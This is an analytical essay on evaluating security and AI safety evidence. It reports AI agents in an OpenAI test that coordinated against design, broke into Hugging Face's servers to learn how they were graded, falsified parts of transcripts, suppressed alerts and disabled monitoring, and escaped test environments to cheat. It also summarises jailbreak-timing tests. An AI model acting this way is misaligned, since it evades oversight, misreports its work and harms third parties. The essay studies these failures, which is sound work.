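The wording of the phishing email affected clicks far more than the training did. A message about Outlook passwords drew clicks from 1.8 percent of recipients, while one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8 percent. A company that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in December could report a 94 percent fall in clicks even if its training had no effect. A falling click rate is weak evidence that training works unless the company also reports the rate for an untrained group.

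Part of the explanation is that few employees read the training. Only people who clicked saw it, more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed 24 percent of them. Employees who finished an interactive session had 19 percent lower odds of clicking later than those who left one unfinished. They may have been more conscientious, although employees who finished a plain-text session showed no such benefit.

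The center also required a yearly security course, and in an average month about 84 percent of employees were up to date with it. Employees who had just taken the course clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before. This is weaker evidence than the trial because everyone had to take the course. Without an untrained group for comparison, a course with a permanent effect would produce the same pattern. Ho and colleagues think a permanent effect is unlikely, since earlier research found that the benefits of such training fade within months.

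An earlier experiment, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that training people after they clicked could make them more likely to fall for later phishing emails. But when employees reported suspicious emails, the company could detect new phishing campaigns quickly. So even if training doesn't reduce clicks, employees may still help protect their company if some of them report phishing emails within minutes.

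Both experiments measured responses to simulated emails rather than losses. Ho and colleagues tested only the effect of the training page, since the untrained group received the same simulated emails, which may themselves keep people alert. They describe a later, smaller study in which Lain's team found that a warning about the consequences of failing future tests worked as well as training. This suggests that most of the benefit of training comes from the reminder it provides. In *Beyond the Click*, Dawkins and Haney still describe the value of phishing training as "hotly-debated".

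A hospital might reasonably pay a little for a reduction of 1.7 points. The training becomes performative when an organization presents it as a main defense and cites completion rates as proof that it works.

### What insurance claims show

Insurers know which customers lost money, and often which security measures those customers had. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), Woods and Seymour used this kind of evidence to revisit the question Woods and Böhme had left open. They reviewed 18 studies of real organizations, seven by academics and eleven from industry. Woods also works for the insurer Coalition (Team Cymru, *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk*), which produced one of the 18 studies.

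Reducing the attack surface, meaning everything an outsider could try to break into, consistently ranked first. Companies do this through hardening, which means closing unneeded network connections and replacing weak default settings. Installing security updates quickly ranked second. In Coalition's data, customers running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim.

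Part of a company's attack surface comes from its size, and better security can't remove that part. One academic study in the review found that the number of addresses and domains a web hosting company managed explained 71 percent of the variation in criminal abuse of its network. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 percent. An AI company with a hundred times as many users as its rival would presumably also see more misuse, even with better safeguards, so a raw count of incidents would mostly reflect its size.

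Selection can also make a measure look more effective than it is, because careful companies tend to do many things well. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. Woods and Seymour cite a finding that 69 percent of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81 percent of those without it. MFA doesn't help anyone recover locked files, so the difference probably arose because companies with MFA were better prepared in other ways.

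Woods and Seymour acknowledge that few of the studies tested cause and effect, and that researchers tend to study whatever is easy to measure. They also worry that companies won't publish evidence against their own products, but are somewhat reassured that the top-ranked measures are routine chores that are hard to sell. This is a good answer to the worry about companies withholding evidence, but it doesn't resolve the measurement problem, because many of the studies relied on scans of companies' systems from outside, which can detect exposed services.

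The most detailed ranking comes from Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker that also advises clients on security and so has an interest in the subject. Its *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of claims and of notices about incidents that had caused no insured loss. For each measure, the analysts divided the rate of these events among companies without it by the rate among companies with it.

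| Measure | Ratio | Companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated hardening | 5.58 | 96% |
| Aim to fix "high" severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Simulated phishing at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Aim to fix "critical" flaws within 7 days | 1.57 | 53% |

The high ratio for hardening may partly reflect other weaknesses, because Marsh McLennan's analysts considered each measure without allowing for the others. Only about 40 in every 1,000 companies lacked hardening, and a company that neglected something so common probably neglected much else. Fixing high-severity flaws looks more useful than fixing critical ones, even though critical flaws are more dangerous. Perhaps only the most diligent companies try to fix the lesser flaws within a week, and they have fewer claims because they are careful in general. General diligence could also explain why simulated phishing looks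 much more useful here than training did in the randomized trial.

Moore adds that companies sometimes answer insurers' questionnaires inaccurately, and that accurate answers go out of date. Attackers change their methods too. Where the entry point was known, the insurer At-Bay traced 73 percent of ransomware attacks on its customers to virtual private networks (VPNs), which staff use to connect remotely, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* (2026). The share was 38 percent in 2023. A ranking based on claims from 2021 could miss this change. But the 73 percent doesn't show how risky VPNs are, because that also depends on how many customers without claims use them.

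Cyber insurers may make their customers safer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares insurers by loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to paying claims and related costs. Over eight years, the quarter of insurers with the lowest ratios averaged 29 percent below the market. The paper argues that accurate pricing can't explain so large a gap, and attributes part of it to the security measures that insurers require. But ranking insurers by loss ratio guarantees a gap, even if the differences between them are entirely due to luck. An insurer can also lower its ratio by turning away risky customers, which doesn't make those customers safer. The paper acknowledges that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurance reduces harm.

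### Having a measure and deploying it fully

Woods and Seymour concluded that how a company implements a measure seems to matter more than whether it has the measure. MFA is their clearest example. In a study of Microsoft accounts, it cut the risk of a break-in by 99 percent. In Marsh McLennan's comparison of whole companies, it had the weakest effect of the eleven measures Woods and Seymour list. Incomplete deployment probably explains part of the difference, though Microsoft was evaluating its own product and Marsh McLennan's larger clients may have faced more skilled attackers.

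Marsh McLennan asked companies whether they used MFA for remote logins, administrators' accounts and their most sensitive data. Taken separately, the ratios were 1.25 for remote logins, 0.85 for administrators' accounts and 0.84 for sensitive data, so the last two went with slightly more incidents. Companies that used MFA in all three places had a ratio of 1.44. A company that used MFA only on its administrators' accounts could still truthfully tell an insurer that it used MFA.

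A measure that covers most of a company can still leave many openings for attackers. If monitoring software runs on 95 percent of a company's laptops, an intruder who tries 20 laptops at random has about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one without it (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64). An intruder who can see which laptops lack the software needs only one attempt.

More recent claims data are consistent with this. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each 25-point increase in the percentage of computers running such software was associated with a 10 percent lower likelihood of a breach. If the reductions compound, a company with full coverage would be about 27 percent less likely to be breached than one with 25 percent coverage (1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 0.27), although both could say they had the software.

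The same release shows that measuring deployment does not remove selection bias. Companies that rehearsed their response to a breach were 13 percent less likely to suffer a serious incident, even though rehearsals mainly prepare them for the aftermath. Marsh McLennan attributes this to better habits that come with planning, but companies that already have good habits may also be more likely to rehearse.

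An AI company's equivalent of a coverage figure would be the share of its products and traffic that a misuse filter checks. A filter might cover the company's public chatbot but not the version that other businesses build into their own software.

### When losses are too rare to count

Claims data can reveal these patterns only because insurers have so many customers. Coalition's customers made claims at a rate of 1.54 percent in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026), which describes a report on more than 100,000 policyholders. If a measure cut this rate by a fifth, researchers would need roughly 23,000 companies with the measure and 23,000 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

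AI catastrophes are far too rare for this method, and few companies build the most capable models. If twelve companies each went five years without a catastrophe, their 60 company-years would rule out only annual risks above about 5 percent per company (3/60). Their loss records would look the same even if six of them had excellent safeguards and the other six had none.

Computer security has the same gap for the most serious attacks. Moore notes that there isn't enough data to estimate the total harm from espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders reached US government agencies through a software company's updates. The attack mattered greatly to national security, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that it was largely uninsured, so it hardly appears in claims data.

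When losses are too rare to compare, researchers can count near misses, events that could have led to serious harm but didn't. An AI company might count the dangerous requests that its filter missed but a human reviewer stopped. In the Israeli survey, about 460 of the 993 companies had handled an incident, but only around 46 of them reported harm, which would have been too few for most comparisons.

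Near-miss counts also rise when a company looks harder, and changes in record-keeping can have the same effect. The insurance broker Aon reports in *Tackling ransomware* that warning signs about clients' monitoring software rose slightly between 2022 and 2024, and thinks better data collection probably explains part of the rise. If regulators or journalists treat a high count as a sign of carelessness, companies have a reason to stop looking. Frequent small failures may also have different causes from rare large ones, as they did on the Deepwater Horizon.

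Another substitute for loss data is the effort an attacker needs, such as how many hours skilled testers take to defeat a safeguard. Testers can measure this before any harm occurs, and a company doesn't score worse for monitoring its systems closely. But the hours cover only the first step in Woods and Böhme's model, from attack to break-in, and not how much harm would follow. They can also fall to almost zero once someone shares a working method. Raising the effort from 10 hours to 40 might discourage a hobbyist but not a well-funded team, and there are no loss records to show how many real attackers between those two extremes would give up. The measure is more reliable for comparing two safeguards, provided that equally skilled testers attack both with the same access and the same definition of success.

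## Published tests and failures of AI companies' safeguards

AI companies have no loss records long enough to compare, so the most useful evidence about outcomes comes from people who deliberately attack the companies' safeguards. A government institute, independent researchers and a campaign group have all published results from such tests. In July 2026, a real failure at OpenAI exposed weaknesses that none of these tests had covered.

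### How long experts need to defeat a safeguard

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, pose as attackers and try to get forbidden answers out of AI models. The companies cooperate, so the tests are announced. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes the testers' goal as a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works on many kinds of malicious request and gets answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The testers found one for every system they tried.

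A pass-or-fail result therefore can't distinguish careful companies from careless ones, since they all fail. The time the experts needed is more informative. They took 10 minutes to get one leading system to answer requests about biological misuse, but more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, with another released six months later. An attack that was already public worked on the first system, while the second required a new one. AISI expects a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack.

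This comparison involves only two systems, and luck affects how quickly a tester finds an attack. AISI doesn't name the systems, so outsiders can't tell whether one company improved or two companies differed. The measure also doesn't cover whether the model's answer is correct or easy enough for a novice to follow.

Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, put the time needed to defeat safeguards at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones. AISI also found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any attack. A company that published only its biology result could make its safeguards as a whole look much stronger than they are.

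AISI found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better. In data from a public hacking competition, capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI concludes that a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much effort and money the company puts into building, testing and deploying it. If so, the hours needed to defeat a safeguard are evidence about the company's investment in it as well as about the model.

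These hours don't measure how quickly the company repairs a weakness. Suppose every new attack takes seven hours to find. If the company blocks each one within a day, someone who wants access throughout a 30-day month must spend 210 hours finding 30 attacks. If the company takes a month to block each one, seven hours are enough. AISI lists faster repair among the reasons for the recent progress, but its published times measure only the first success. With an open-weight model, the company can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

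AISI doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, but it argues that strong protection on the most capable models can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, giving society time to prepare. A safeguard that an expert can defeat in seven hours may therefore still be substantive. The published times cover systems released by October 2025, so they are a poor guide to how well current models would resist attack.

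### Whether an expensive safeguard shows that a company is serious

AISI attributes much of the progress in biology to extra layers of protection, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations as they happen. Monitoring uses computing power, and any filter will block some harmless requests and annoy the customers who made them. A company's willingness to accept these drawbacks can look like evidence that it takes safety seriously.

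The computing bill is a poor signal by Spence's condition because it burdens careful and careless companies about equally. A careless company can also set its filter to block almost nothing, so it pays for the computing but loses no customers.

Falling costs can mislead too. Suppose a company's first filter adds 20 percent to its computing bill and stops 95 percent of attacks, and a year later a better design stops the same share but adds only 1 percent. Customers are just as well protected, and the company can now afford to run the filter on more of its products, but someone who judged the company by its spending would think it had lost interest in safety.

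The filter's cost is therefore informative mainly alongside the share of attacks it stops and the share of harmless requests it blocks. Cost is stronger evidence of seriousness when the company gains no reputation by paying it. A company that pays to monitor a model the public has never heard of presumably expects the monitoring to work. But outsiders rarely learn about such spending.

### Results with and without safeguards

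In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published through the research organization FAR.AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should publish results from tests without safeguards, which show what dangerous things a model can do, and from tests with safeguards, which show how much of that a user can get. They illustrated the argument with four models then in wide use. They tested each model's knowledge of chemistry, then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to build a chemical weapon.

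| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Comparing the models' safety requires both columns. o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro look about equally safe in the right-hand column, but o1 would be a much more knowledgeable assistant to someone who defeated its safeguards or stole its weights. GPT-4o complied with dangerous requests more than three times as often as o1, although the two look the same in the middle column.

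Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they used questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They also stress that this was a demonstration, with arbitrary thresholds for what counts as dangerous. All four models are now old, but the argument doesn't depend on those particular models.

A single figure can mislead, as an invented example shows. Two companies each report that their model gives useful answers to 5 percent of dangerous requests. Without safeguards, the first company's model would answer 6 percent, because it lacks the knowledge to answer more, and the second company's would answer 50 percent. The first company's safeguards therefore stop only one in six of those answers, while the second company's stop nine in ten. If the companies each release a new model that would answer 80 percent without safeguards, and their safeguards work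 as well as before, the first company's model will answer about 67 percent and the second company's 8 percent.

AISI's findings strengthen the case for publishing a model's test results both with and without safeguards. A universal jailbreak gets answers nearly as accurate as those of an unprotected model, so the result without safeguards is a reasonable estimate of what a skilled attacker can get with enough time. The result with safeguards better describes what a casual user can get. A company that publishes only the result with safeguards leaves out what skilled attackers can get, and they are the people most likely to cause serious harm.

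In mid-2025, companies differed widely in which safety test results they published. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had published results for o1 both with safeguards and from versions that refused less. Anthropic had published only results from versions of its models that refused less, and Google had published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Meta said only vaguely that it had detected no meaningful danger, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for its R1 model. Bowen and colleagues want companies to disclose, at a minimum, whether a model passes a danger threshold set in advance, and they want government institutes to be able to test the model without safeguards themselves.

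### Campaigners posing as teenagers

Most users are not experts trying to defeat a safeguard, and some are children. For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested what children might encounter by opening ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds. Researchers used 20 set prompts in recorded conversations of up to two hours about mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse, and got harmful content within minutes. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) reports that Associated Press journalists reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. ChatGPT typically warned against risky behavior but then gave detailed, personalized plans for it.

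A test with real accounts covers the whole product, including the sign-up page. OpenAI's rules required parental consent for users under 18, but CCDH found that ChatGPT neither checked ages nor recorded consent. Experts who tested only the model would have missed this. Any protection meant for minors would have been unreliable if OpenAI didn't know which users were minors.

CCDH's most quoted figure comes from a different test, in which its researchers sent prompts through the API, the connection that software developers use to build on OpenAI's models, and classified 638 of 1,200 responses (53 percent) as harmful. Education Week (2025) attributed all 1,200 responses to the fake teenagers, but Altiorem's *Fake friend*, a summary of the report, makes clear that they came through the API. The 53 percent therefore doesn't measure how ChatGPT treated accounts that appeared to belong to children.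 The harmful-response rate was highest for prompts about eating disorders, at 66 percent. Nearly half of the harmful responses offered a personalized follow-up.

The 1,200 responses came from only 60 prompts (three sets of 20), an average of 20 responses per prompt. A model's responses to the same prompt tend to be similar, so the margin of error is somewhere between about 3 percentage points, if all the responses were independent, and about 13, if only the 60 prompts counted. CCDH chose prompts on sensitive subjects, so 53 percent is not an estimate of how often real teenagers get harmful answers. CCDH also decided which responses counted as harmful, and because it campaigns on the issue, it benefits from alarming results, much as companies benefit from reassuring ones.

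CCDH later repeated the questions on GPT-5, which OpenAI had launched in August 2025 and described as safer. According to Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online safety initiative, the share of harmful responses rose from 43 to 53 percent. But *Fake Friend* had already reported 53 percent for the older model, which would mean the share didn't change. Even a 10-point difference could be due to chance, because with only 60 prompts the margin of error for the difference would be about 18 points. The retest doesn't support the claim that GPT-5 was safer, and it is only weak evidence that the model was worse.

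OpenAI has since faced lawsuits from at least eight states, which allege that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults. In October 2026, OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). A lower rate of harmful answers in a new test with teenagers' accounts would be better evidence that the protections work than OpenAI's statement that it built them.

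The CCDH and AISI results are compatible, because a company can make its models hard to misuse for biology while neglecting eating disorders. CCDH's fixed list of prompts could become less useful over time, since a model might come to recognize it as a test.

### Models used inside the companies

AISI's figures mostly cover released models, and CCDH tested only a product on sale. Companies also run models internally, including newer ones that nobody outside has tested. At a briefing in September 2026, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI warned that these internal models haven't necessarily had much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed." Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Chan said missing safeguards may have contributed to recent incidents but did not point to a specific case.

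Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during tests, and that these models lacked the monitoring and classifiers that protect its public models. OpenAI (2026) also said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" for the evaluation that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

To learn the most a model can do, evaluators have to remove filters that would stop it from trying, and Bowen and colleagues want companies to publish this kind of result. But evaluators don't have the same reason to turn off monitoring, because software that reads a model's reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behavior need not lower the model's score. OpenAI had such monitors on many of its training runs and on most internal use of its coding agents, but not on this test. It now requires them whenever a model at least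 as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or in an evaluation.

Monitoring that covers most of a company's AI use can still miss most of the danger. Suppose a company monitors 95 percent of its internal AI use, and the other 5 percent consists of hacking tests that are 50 times as likely to go badly wrong. The unmonitored tests would then account for about 72 percent of the expected accidents (5 × 50 = 250, out of 250 + 95 = 345). Outsiders would need to know which uses the company doesn't monitor as well as the overall percentage.

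### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test that led to the break-in used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some may have had no solution. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without open internet access.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the exercises were scored. They already had a way to get the correct answers, but believed that a grader would check how they got them. OpenAI had not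 included that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline that begins well before the attack:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
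| July 8 | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the affected system, and agents start communicating again |
| July 11 | Agents begin running commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible |

Staff had therefore seen a warning more than seven weeks before OpenAI stopped the tests. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand how much it mattered. One of the main weaknesses in this case was that the warning did not reach someone with the authority to act on it. AISI's tests don't cover that, because they measure how long one barrier holds against an attacker. Testers can also stage only the failures they imagine, and it would have taken unusual foresight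 to imagine hundreds of separate agents starting to work together.

OpenAI later estimated that the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT, which were missing from these exercises, could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during them more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had improved its monitors using what it learned from that incident, so they may do less well against a new kind of failure.

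An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody acted on the warning in May. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring also relies on accurate records of what agents did, but Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of them.

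The incident, like a failure in a very small test, gives little idea of how often such failures happen. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 that joined the attack were at most 3.5 percent of them. That figure is hard to interpret because the agents influenced one another. The attack may have been one failure that spread rather than 700 separate ones, so the next thousand runs might produce no attackers or many.

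The investigation also had limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### What OpenAI changed

After the incident, OpenAI isolated the research model that had led the attack, paused a stage of training for its latest models, and moved staff to security and safety work. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI described the cost and delays as significant but gave no figure.

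A delay of this kind is probably better evidence of seriousness than the price of a filter, because it gives competitors time to catch up, which should matter most to a company that cares mainly about speed. But OpenAI accepted the delay under intense public scrutiny. Fifteen states had joined a coalition demanding transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and in August the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena. A careless company might have paused too, because it would have had so much to gain from appearing responsible.

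Later results are a better test of the changes, and they are mixed. Gioino reports that in late September OpenAI disclosed another escape from a test environment and paused training for the second time in three months. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. These findings suggest that the repairs were incomplete, but they may also mean that OpenAI had become better at noticing problems. It would help to know how long the later problems lasted before anyone stopped them, since hours instead of weeks would be a clear improvement.

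### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes protections while training and experimenting with its models, despite having assured the public that it strictly controlled these sessions. The complaint calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, and pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports it had published.

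The parties also disagree about who found the problem. OpenAI said in July that its security team had discovered the activity, but according to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face. KQED, a public broadcaster in California, reported that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. By OpenAI's own timeline, the alert that led to its investigation came three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion, so on either account OpenAI's monitoring was too slow to protect Hugging Face.

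Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of losing control of agents in tests, but had made only 27 public. If both numbers count the same kind of event, outsiders knew about at most a third of them. The difference could be partly due to different definitions of an incident, or to incidents that OpenAI was still investigating.

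California wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court may count differently, but the ordered changes and giving up profits probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

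### Why a company that discloses more may look worse

A company can look less safe because it detects more of its incidents or publishes more of those it detects. Suppose one company has 80 incidents in a year, detects 90 percent of them and publishes 75 percent of those, so the public hears about 54. A second company has 200 incidents, detects 25 percent and publishes 20 percent of those, so the public hears about 10. The second company looks more than five times as safe, although it has two and a half times as many incidents.

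OpenAI's record may suffer from this effect. *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, published by The Decoder, reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies and that Anthropic has reported agents escaping test environments to cheat. Nobody has published a comparable count for another company, so OpenAI's count of 80 can't by itself show that OpenAI is more careless than its rivals.

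Disclosure also gives opponents evidence. Boone reports that California's complaint cites OpenAI's October admission about disabled monitoring and a later OpenAI research report which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A rival that had never looked for these problems would have had nothing to admit. But California also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and disclosing too little, so the lawsuit gives companies reasons both to disclose problems and to stay silent. Which reason is stronger will depend on what the court decides and how other companies interpret it.

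A company that thinks only of its own interests will hide an incident if it expects disclosure to hurt it more than the risk of being caught. If being caught would hurt it four times as much as disclosure, it will stay silent whenever it thinks the chance of being caught is below 25 percent. Voluntary disclosure is therefore the strongest evidence of candor when nobody else was likely to find out. OpenAI's July 21 announcement is weaker evidence, because Hugging Face had already published news of the attack and was investigating it. The October admission concerned events inside OpenAI that outsiders would have struggled to discover, but California had served the company with an investigative subpoena on September 30, so OpenAI had reason to think the state might find out anyway.

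Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that a harsh report might make AI companies less willing to invite researchers in after the next serious incident. They say this concern influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. If every company had to show a regulator the same kind of log, a company could no longer make its record look better by staying silent. It could still do so by not looking for incidents, unless the regulator also checked how much of its AI use it monitored.

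## What safety frameworks, pledges and grades reveal

No regulator yet receives comparable incident logs from every AI company, so outsiders mostly judge companies by their published policies and researchers' grades. These grades largely measure what companies write rather than how well their safeguards work. A company's conduct reveals more once a promise becomes hard to keep, and several of the largest companies have weakened promises as their models approached the relevant thresholds.

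### Public evidence about promises to the White House

Between 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety and security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) splits these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Leaks and press reports did not count.

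The 16 companies scored 52 percent on average, ranging from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on that measure, so the other five averaged about 54 percent (16 × 17 ÷ 5).

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still protect its weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may keep quiet for security reasons, and that some of the 16 largely don't develop models. But they think companies could disclose more without harming themselves, for example by confirming that they have an insider threat program without explaining how it works. The 17 percent is therefore good evidence that outsiders can't check this commitment, but weak evidence about how easily a thief could steal the weights.

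The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They may be more careful than the others, or they may have more staff to write reports. The scores don't show which, because all 30 indicators are process indicators and none measures how many attacks a safeguard stopped.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

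In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the promises in twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, decides how much risk to accept, reduces risk, and assigns responsibility. On each criterion, a framework scored from 0 percent, if it didn't mention the subject, to 100 percent, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

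Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent. Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. These scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries that have managed serious risks for decades. But a framework that matched the best existing score on every criterion would reach 54 percent, three times the median, so immature science can't explain the whole shortfall. The gap was widest for assigning responsibility, where the best existing practices would score 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, which companies in other industries have long used.

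Stelling and colleagues say they scored whether companies had made commitments, not how good those commitments were. A company could set a danger threshold so high that no model would reach it in time and still earn points for having one. It could also break its promises without losing any points. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a report on them.

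The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that also helped write the framework of G42, a technology company that came third. They disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they were too generous.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of what companies do. Its Summer 2026 edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected public material up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best and could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

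Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. A strict panel would lower everyone's grades without necessarily changing the ranking. But Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their models' weights and leave safety controls to customers, which would affect the ranking.

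Unlike the other two assessments, the index has a domain for outcomes, called Current Harms. It includes models' results on safety benchmarks and companies' records of serious incidents. But it also includes process indicators, such as whether a company watermarks its models' output. The institute calls benchmark results a floor rather than a full picture of harm.

Current Harms also counts for only a sixth of the overall grade. If Anthropic's grade in that domain had been an F instead of a B-, its overall grade would have fallen only from C+ to C. Information Sharing has the same weight. Its ten indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence for now, though a company's position on that call reveals little about its filters.

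The Risk Assessment domain is more informative than a count of promises because it covers tests that companies have run. For example, reviewers found that OpenAI finished external testing only after a period of broad internal use. Those tests could still have delayed a public release, but they came too late to affect the decision to start using the model internally.

| Assessment | What earns a high score | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
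|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of keeping promises | 83% | 52% (average) | 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues | Firm and detailed promises | 34% | 18% (median) | 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | A good opinion from the reviewers | C+ | D- (median) | F |

### Whether the grades predict safer conduct

None of the three assessments tested whether companies with higher scores later behave more safely. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a link between better frameworks and lower risk. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify individual companies' claims and must assume official reports are truthful.

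The institute's reviewers and Stelling's team ranked the five companies they both covered almost identically for the quality of their frameworks. That agreement offers little reassurance because the assessments weren't independent. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for that domain, so the two would probably have agreed even if SaferAI had overlooked something important. Assessments with a different scope agree less. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, while the AI Lab Watch scorecard, which covers more than frameworks, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent.

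Properly testing whether the grades predict companies' later conduct would be difficult. With only nine companies, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant. Researchers would also need a measure of conduct that doesn't come from the companies, because companies that monitor their models more closely report more incidents. The time AISI's experts need to defeat a safeguard would be a suitable measure, but AISI doesn't name the companies.

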